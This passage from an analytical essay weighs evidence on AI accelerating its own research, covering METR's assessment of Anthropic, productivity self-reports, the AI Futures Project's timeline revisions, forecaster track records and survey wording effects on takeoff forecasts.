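|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.05x | 1.08x |
| 1.4x | 1.20x | 1.32x |
| 1.9x | 1.45x | 1.72x |
| 2.9x | 1.95x | 2.52x |

The answer depends more on the pace estimate than on the estimate of AI's share. The pace estimate also determines whether the result is surprising, since 1.32x is almost what Greenblatt had expected and 1.72x is far above it. But readers can't freely combine the columns and rows, because METR guessed AI's share while believing that the pace had roughly doubled, and might have guessed differently if it had believed the figure was 1.4x.

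### Self-reports and labour uplift

In informal polls answered with emoji reactions, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the answer were accurate, it would describe labour uplift, which is how much faster people do their own work, and overall progress could still be only twice as fast.

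Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much labour uplift it would take to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. AI capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they provided two thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

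Better algorithms require computing power for experiments as well as research labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the growth model with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, doubling algorithmic progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to account for ideas already used up during months of faster progress, and arrives at a labour uplift of perhaps 10x. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

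Cotra finds it striking that her 10x is close to the staff's 12x, but the match is weaker support than it looks because her answer depends heavily on the pace she starts from. If AI has raised the pace only to 1.32x, algorithmic progress must be about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast. That requires a labour uplift of 2x to 3x before allowing for used-up ideas, which would make the staff's answer several times too high. We can't use the poll to decide which pace is right unless we already know how accurate such polls are.

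There are reasons to doubt self-reported productivity gains. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without any AI if all its technical employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. An earlier survey of heavy users gave a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a forum comment shared by wunan, so a few people must have given much larger answers than the rest. METR (2026) had objected in May to the small sample and the framing of a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports.

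### METR's developer trials

The best-known evidence against relying on self-reports is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed that it had saved them 20%.

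The trial tested tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is poor evidence about what AI does for researchers in late 2026. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is less outdated, because it concerns people's ability to judge their own speed. But dividing every later self-report by a fixed correction would be a mistake, because someone who misjudges a small effect may still notice a very large one.

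In a follow-up reported in February 2026, METR (2026) found that programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, a problem the first trial had mostly avoided. If AI would have helped most on those tasks, the trial underestimated the speed-up. This problem will get worse as the tools improve and people become less willing to work without them.

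Neither trial could have measured the pace of AI progress, because the programmers were maintaining existing software, whereas AI researchers spend much of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results. A forecaster who cites the 2025 trial as evidence against METR's 2026 assessment is comparing different people, tools and quantities.

### Code, test results and revenue

Measures of output are easier to collect but are less direct evidence of whether AI speeds up research. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Anthropic's typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Tom's Hardware also points out that the numbers were unaudited and that Anthropic published them days after filing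 to go public.

The same set of figures includes a test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. This is good evidence that AI can do one useful, easily checked research task. Research as a whole may have sped up far less, because that code may have been a small part of what was slowing it down.

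Revenue is even less direct evidence. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Todd shows that this apparent acceleration could come from the mix of companies. If one company's revenue starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.4-fold, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The same could happen in any index that combines several companies.

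### Google DeepMind's conflicting finding

Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some components of research while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

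On 29 November, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict this by calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article defines the term broadly, as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Help of that kind can be a major factor in how a company works without yet having changed the company's overall pace.

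Figures in the same article show how this could happen. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If people have to stay involved in nearly every change, their time can still limit the pace of work even when AI writes most of the code. Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but a company can release models more often without making faster progress, by dividing the same improvement among more of them.

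The October finding deserves more weight than the November remark because it is an answer to a defined question about the whole research process. It is still a company's assessment of itself, and the word "significant" is compatible with some acceleration. AI's effect on research may also have actually changed between September and late November. A new estimate made with the same method would be more informative than another interview.

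Google DeepMind's finding makes it harder to treat 1.9x as the pace of the whole industry, but it doesn't refute METR's finding, because the two companies may use AI differently or have models of different quality. If the difference between the companies is real, knowing its cause would help forecasters judge whether other companies could catch up within a month or would need years.

### How the AI Futures Project got to 2027

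In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They first calculated that METR's report implied AI was making AI research go 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's model, their most aggressive, the chance of a pace of at least 1.7x in November 2026 had been less than 4%.

They then projected forward in several ways. "Research taste" in the table means skill at judging which experiments are worth running.

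| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace lasts |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 | Staff judge their own speed well |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 | The last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones |
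| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research | July or December 2027 | Either the self-reports are accurate or AI had no meaningful effect a year earlier |
| Keep only those runs of the group's full model that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) | The 1.7x is correct, and so is the model's structure |

The five methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. All of them use information from or about Anthropic, and several would fail together if its recent progress turned out to be temporary or its index misleading. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that software progress can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is the main point in dispute.

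For the last method in the table, the forecasters run the full model with many different input values and discard the possible histories that don't match the new estimate. Few histories reach 1.7x so early, so those that remain tend to have unusual inputs, such as AI that already has the research taste of a typical human researcher. When the forecasters also required a pace of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because many of the fastest histories had been accelerating more steeply than that.

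Filtering treats the measurement as correct, but a result this surprising deserves more doubt than usual. Suppose the true chance of such an acceleration had been 4%, and that an assessment would detect a real acceleration 90% of the time and mistakenly report one 10% of the time when there was none. Out of 1,000 cases, there would be 36 correct reports and 96 mistaken ones, so a report would have only a 27% chance of being right. These error rates are invented, and nobody should trust the model's 4% that much, but the forecasters still have to decide how far to blame the model and how far to doubt the measurement. They looked for faults in the model and could not reach strong conclusions about what had gone wrong. They also said that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though probably none that would change the main result.

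The forecast also depends on the speed-up continuing. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is weaker evidence than showing that no bottleneck exists, and outsiders can't inspect the analysis. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. The AI Futures Project's forecast therefore predicts a change in what AI does as well as an increase in how much it does. The group is less sure about the next step, giving a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

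### How far the evidence should move a forecast

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that a rapid takeoff will begin within five years, which is about the highest figure that past technologies would support. The reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI would by now have roughly doubled a leading company's research pace if such a takeoff is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Finding that the pace has doubled then has a likelihood ratio of 50/20, or 2.5. A probability of 20% equals odds of 0.25 (one to four). Multiplying by 2.5 gives odds of 0.625, or a probability of 38%.

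This calculation assumes that the doubling happened, whereas the reader only knows that someone has reported one. Suppose an assessment would always detect a real doubling but would also report one in a sixth of the cases where none had occurred. The probability of such a report is then

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 58% if a rapid takeoff is coming
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 33% if it isn't.

The ratio falls to 1.75 and the final probability to 30%. A modest chance of measurement error has removed nearly half of the increase.

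Counting the same evidence repeatedly has the opposite effect. METR's report, Cotra's article and the AI Futures Project's new forecast all appeared within a week, but Cotra and the AI Futures Project were mainly interpreting METR's result. A reader could easily count the three as separate evidence, and applying the ratio of 1.75 three times would raise the 20% to 57%. Cotra and the AI Futures Project may offer new arguments, which deserve some weight, but they did not measure Anthropic's progress again.

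Google DeepMind's finding of no significant acceleration is only weak evidence against a rapid takeoff, because many companies would probably report the same thing a year or two before one. If the finding is 0.8 times as likely when a rapid takeoff is coming as when one isn't, the reader's 30% probability of a rapid takeoff falls to 26%.

People who know this evidence well still disagree. In late November, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had worked on Epoch AI's estimates of the returns to software research, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of more than four, which is larger than the effect of METR's report in either version of the example, so most of their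 disagreement must come from what they believed beforehand or how they expect the feedback loop to behave.

A second estimate from Anthropic in 2027 could distinguish between their views better than the first did. If AI is compounding its own progress, the pace should rise well above 2x as AI takes over more of the work. If hiring, a slow baseline or a single jump explains most of the 1.9x, the pace should level off or fall even while AI writes more of the code. METR would need to use the same index and baseline both times and publish enough intermediate measures for others to repeat the calculation.

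## Judging forecasters by their record

When well-informed people disagree as widely as Kokotajlo and Erdil do, readers can compare how accurate their earlier forecasts were. The comparison helps only if someone has scored those forecasts fairly and if skill on the scored questions carries over to takeoff.

### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecaster's probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

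Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If the same forecaster reports 100% to sound decisive, the expected score is 0.30, which is worse.

In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025, so their squared error was (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95. AI experts gave 8.6%, for a squared error of 0.84. Both scores are close to 1, the worst possible, and differ little. But the experts thought the event nearly four times as probable, so the result favours them by a likelihood ratio of 3.7 to one. Squared error understates differences between small probabilities,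 which makes the likelihood ratio more useful for events that many people consider unlikely, such as a rapid takeoff.

One miss doesn't prove that the 2.3% forecast was unreasonable, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 cases. Checking requires many forecasts, to see whether events given a 2.3% chance happen about 2.3% of the time. Forecasters who pass this test at every level of probability are well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions, which found that collective forecasts were generally well calibrated but showed systematic bias on some highly consequential subjects. Nobody can test calibration on takeoffs, because none has happened.

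### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 80 superforecasters and 89 experts who worked through four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By the time of the first scoring, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI achieved on four tests:

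| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

All four results depend on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who misjudged that would probably have missed on all of them. If they amount to a single observation, the evidence favours the experts by only between two to one and four to one. Multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to one, but only if the results were independent.

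The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts in green technology were too optimistic about their field. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Expecting fast technological progress therefore made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

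Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Such rules are hard to beat in ordinary years, but assuming no change would miss every takeoff, and extending the trend would miss any takeoff that departed from it.

In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. With so few resolved questions, most of them not about AI, the study could have missed a modest link. Still, the result doesn't support either side's claim that the better forecasters share its view. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters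 gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month until 2028. In the first results, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and AI solved one in September 2026.

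That 60% forecast has a squared-error score of 0.16, which looks good even though the event came 14 years before the deadline. A forecaster can do well on a distant deadline while badly misjudging speed, which is what people disagree about when they argue about takeoff. Asking about several deadlines exposes the error. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, had given a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, a forecast that scores 0.86.

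The panel also underestimated AI progress in programming. Its median expert expected AI to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

One of LEAP's best-known figures can't be scored as a probability. The institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the best match. Someone who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose it would give the same answer as someone who saw a 23% chance that everyone would. The institute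 corrected its report.

### Grading two scenarios

Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how far each quantity had moved with how far *AI 2027* predicted it would move. They calculated that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, and at 75% once they had more data. At 65%, a change predicted to take ten months takes a little over fifteen.

These averages combine very uneven results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted that AI would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI's speed-up of software research was well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated its starting level. One of them suggested in a comment for the AI Futures Project that the grade was arguably too harsh, because they had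 published before METR's 2025 developer trial.

The choice of averaging method affects the result about as much as the new data did. Averaging over categories of prediction gives the 65%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on METR's time horizon was 66% as fast as the forecasters' published graph showed, but that graph contained an error, and progress was 104% as fast as their model actually implied.

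In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%. By then they had dropped the old predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been slow. Part of the improvement since February may come from this change. They also recorded clear misses, such as the scenario's prediction that China would centralise its AI projects by mid-2026.

The grade is useful for judging the early part of the scenario. Kokotajlo also uses it to adjust the later dates, putting fully automated coding in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario predicts that AI will speed up its own development, and stretching all the dates by the same factor assumes this prediction is right except for its timing.

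Kokotajlo's reputation rests more on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an assessor picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The last two counts are sums of the yearly figures; the printed totals are 8 and 6.) The share judged fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The assessor spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague.

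Kokotajlo predicted that developers would get better answers by letting models work for longer and by having groups of them check each other's output. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), he says he just asked what the obvious next step was, and was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He also discusses his misses. AI propaganda had much less visible effect than he had feared, new chip factories took longer to build, and companies trained their agents on mathematics and programming instead of video games. Even though the scoring is rough, this is an impressive record for a detailed story about such a fast-changing field.

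### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with what had happened by October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April |
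| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| When AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, that AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thinks it would have been wise to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. That margin is generous, because an error of a factor of three would turn a predicted one-year takeoff into a three-year one.

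Todd's title is too sweeping for short-range forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in a survey about the end of 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. People who forecast a year ahead did much better than those who had to guess whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd says he often placed his own forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

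Todd, like most forecasters, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he counts that as correct.

### Reading a series of revisions

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates many times since it published *AI 2027*. The table combines dates from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and later updates. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose.

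| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, METR's developer trial |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario, a new model |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
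| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on labour uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Several newspapers overstated the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast. They compared his later median of about 2030 with 2027, the most likely year in the original forecast, rather than with his earlier median of 2028.

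Revising a forecast often is better than ignoring new evidence, but the revisions should be hard to predict. Someone who gives an event 20% today and expects to give it 30% next month should say 30% now. Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier every time, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly. This is only weak evidence, since a single long run of surprising progress could cause the same pattern. Since April 2025 the group has moved its dates in both directions, which is more reassuring.

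The reason for a revision also matters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) cited new measurements, but Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months. A commenter on the update revised their position with no new data. They first placed themselves between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then looked at their numbers again and decided they were close to Lifland on both milestones.

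To see how firmly the evidence holds a forecast in place, a reader can vary an uncertain input. The group's simplest model from August takes labour uplift in coding, subtracts one, and assumes that the remainder doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20x. If uplift is now 2x, the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's sources for the 2x ranged from 1.04x, which he treated as something like a lower bound, to 4x in a survey of Anthropic's staff:

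| Uplift in August 2026 | Months to an automated coder | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 13 | September 2027 |

So the date moves by more than two and a half years depending on which measurement of the present you accept. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that three methods, based on uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave him nearly the same answer. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group acknowledged that existing views might have influenced such choices. Within three months, the whole group had moved to earlier dates because of METR's report.

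Readers can also check how wide a forecaster's ranges are and whether they narrow over time. In August, Lifland and colleagues published 80% ranges for when an automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland is honest about his uncertainty, but almost nothing that happens in the next few years could contradict his range. When asked whether another year of data should narrow these ranges, a member of the AI Futures Project said that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". If the ranges are still as wide after several years of revisions, the forecasters are probably not learning much about the date from the data.

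On this evidence, the group is responsive and unusually open about its reasons. Its models are weak at predicting dates, mainly because nobody has measured their most important inputs well.

### From a good record to a takeoff forecast

Williams is sceptical of a rapid takeoff, but he thinks the forecasting record on AI capabilities favours the people who expect one. He cites the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. Both are fair examples, but people remember them because their outcomes were striking. If forecasters correctly gave a 2.3% chance to each of 38 independent events, there would be a 59% chance that at least one would happen, and people would remember that one. Selecting memorable examples can't explain everything, though, because the superforecasters' forecasts were too low on all four AI tests.

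Forecasters may get attention because of one lucky success. *Introducing AI 2027* opens with the success of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. If 200 people had each written a scenario that year, and each had a 1% chance of matching events as well as his did by luck, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would succeed. Few people wrote anything so detailed at the time, so luck is a weaker explanation than this hypothetical suggests. A larger problem is that his 35 scored predictions all come from one picture of how language models would develop, so his 19 successes are much closer to one or two independent ones.

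More importantly, none of these successes concerned a takeoff. The 2021 scenario stops in 2026 and assumed that AI would not yet have raised GDP growth. Todd expected the same, as would most people who expect a slow takeoff. Forecasters who predicted fast progress on benchmarks would have equally good records today whether they expected a slow or a rapid takeoff to follow. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do next year, but it is much weaker evidence about whether returns to software research will stay high once AI does that research.

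The closest thing to a scored forecast about takeoff went badly. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive model gave such a speed-up a chance of under 4%. If METR was right about Anthropic, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The model predicted progress that was too slow, which encourages people who expect a rapid takeoff, but the error gives no reason to trust the model's predictions for later years.

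Forecasting skill may also fade as the type of question changes. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success decays on less traditional ones, such as conditional forecasts. Most takeoff forecasts are conditional, and nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecast dates accounted for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed they did not.

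Forecasters can make their predictions easier to judge by also predicting what should happen sooner. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but put the chance of it coming true at around 6% and said that more precise definitions and predictions of what should happen first would have helped. For a takeoff forecast, the most useful early predictions are about the pace of progress, because people who expect a rapid takeoff should give different numbers from people who expect a slow one.

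## Finding biases in experts and futurists

A bias is a tendency to err in a particular direction. There are no outcomes yet to compare takeoff forecasts with, but readers can check whether a forecast changes with things that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the question or who pays the forecaster. Researchers have measured a few such effects in forecasts about AI. Other biases are well established in other fields, but their effect on AI forecasts is conjecture.

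### The wording of the question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a large effect of wording in an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour, the forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

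Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates people gave for tasks and for occupations should be close together. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 editions, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made people think of obstacles. In the preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

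Readers can make the same mistake. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A reader who accepted this could cite the survey as evidence that AI would take 69 years to spread through the economy, even though much of the 69-year gap may come from the survey's wording.

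The form of the answer also affects forecasts. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned some people to name the year in which the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task would reach 50%, and others to give the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group expected it in 17 years and the second in 34. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so forecasts can't be corrected by simply shifting them earlier or later. The best correction is to ask in several ways and treat the spread of answers as part of the uncertainty. A takeoff forecaster could estimate both how long the takeoff will last and the chance that it will last less than a year, then check that the answers agree.

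The survey also asked about takeoff directly. These are the median answers from 2023:

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Is the argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct? | About an even chance (41–60%) |
| Will technological progress be dramatically faster two years after machines outperform humans at every task? | 20% |
| Will it be dramatically faster after 30 years? | 80% |
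| Will AI be vastly better than humans in all professions after two years? | 10% |
| Will it be vastly better after 30 years? | 60% |

Only the last figure had changed since 2016, when it was 50%. Someone could quote 10%, 20% or about 50% from the same survey as the chance AI researchers give to a rapid takeoff. Part of the difference is reasonable, because the argument in the first row allows up to five years. If the chance of much faster progress is 20% over two years and stays the same each year, it reaches 1 − 0.8^2.5, or 43%, after five. But the first question also presents the argument without objections, and asks whether a feedback loop "could" make progress more than ten times faster. Both may make people more likely to agree, though nobody seems to have tested this.

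A median near 50% is also consistent with most people leaning one way or the other. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 edition, half put the chance at 40% or less, 29% put it above 60%, and only 21% chose the middle range.

These figures are old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large survey.

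### What past predictions show

Old predictions provide separate evidence. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions made since the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if it was a range. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts did no better than anyone else. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34% of expert predictions and 39% of the others, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

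The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, points out that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was wrong, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them:

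| Predictor | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are very sparse, but the groups do look different. All except the last still favour dates 10 to 25 years away. Predictors may favour this range because it makes their work seem relevant with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. This is conjecture, since an honest forecaster with only a vague sense of the date might choose the same range. A predicted date that moves a year later every year is a better sign of bias. Current forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 don't fit the 10-to-25-year pattern, because they can soon be checked.

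Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 17% would have done so by chance if the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death. The data therefore give little support to this popular reason for dismissing futurists.

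The paper gives a stronger general reason for caution. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A takeoff would happen once, and no forecaster has had feedback on one. A follow-up paper, which Armstrong summarises in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases and found that experts were generally overconfident. Two of the five were criticisms of AI by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, so the warning also applies to confident sceptics.

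### Who becomes an expert, and who answers

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so a survey of AGI researchers partly measures why they chose the field. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 how soon superintelligence would follow AI that could do most human jobs:

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
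|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

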